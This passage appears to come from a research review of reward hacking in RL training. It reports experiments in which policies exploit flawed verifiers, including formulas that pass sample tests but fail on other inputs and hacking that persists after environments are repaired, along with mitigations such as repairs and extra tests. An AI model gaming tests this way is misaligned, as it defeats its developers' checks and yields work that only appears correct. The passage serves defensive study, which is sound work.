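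Either of two changes prevented nearly all the hacking. When Lu and colleagues instead repaired tasks during training, as the policy exploited them, hacking fell to 0.30 percent. When they made the repairs before training but copied each one to similar tasks, they protected 192 tasks and hacking fell to 0.05 percent. Doing both protected all 256 tasks, and hacking fell to 0.06 percent. The initial policy never exploited the flaws in the 64 tasks that copying before training left unprotected. Those tasks accounted for 14 of the 19 remaining hacks, and they might have mattered more if training had run longer than 160 steps.

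Other flaws appeared only during training. In 32 separate tasks, the verifier was well isolated but ran only two or three sample tests. The policy produced formulas that gave the right answers for the samples but wrong ones for other inputs. Whenever passing solutions disagreed with each other, a model wrote extra tests, which cut hacking on these tasks from 22.3 to 2.1 percent.

A policy that has already learned to hack can keep hacking on other tasks after its training environment is repaired. Lu and colleagues started one run from a checkpoint that had already learned to hack. Hacking on the repaired training tasks dropped from 88 percent to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the policy still hacked in 86 percent of its attempts at new, unrepaired tasks. Repairing a flaw is therefore much more useful before the policy learns to exploit it than afterwards.

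### Exploits the policy would never reach

An attacker may also find exploits that the policy would never use. The developer then spends money fixing harmless flaws, and the fixes may cause honest work to be rejected. None of the hacker-fixer experiments trained a policy on the repaired environments, so they don't show how many of the repairs would have mattered. Bukharin and colleagues did train policies, and the longer safe runs suggest that at least some of the odd-looking flaws their attacker found were related to ones that ordinary training reaches.

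If a repair is easy and honest solutions still pass, the developer can make it without settling whether training would find the exploit. Otherwise, the developer can use the attack as the worked example that forecasting methods need, and estimate how close the policy is to the exploit. If the policy seems far from it, the developer has reason to postpone the repair and watch for the exploit during the run. Monitoring is still needed because the estimate covers only the route the attacker took.
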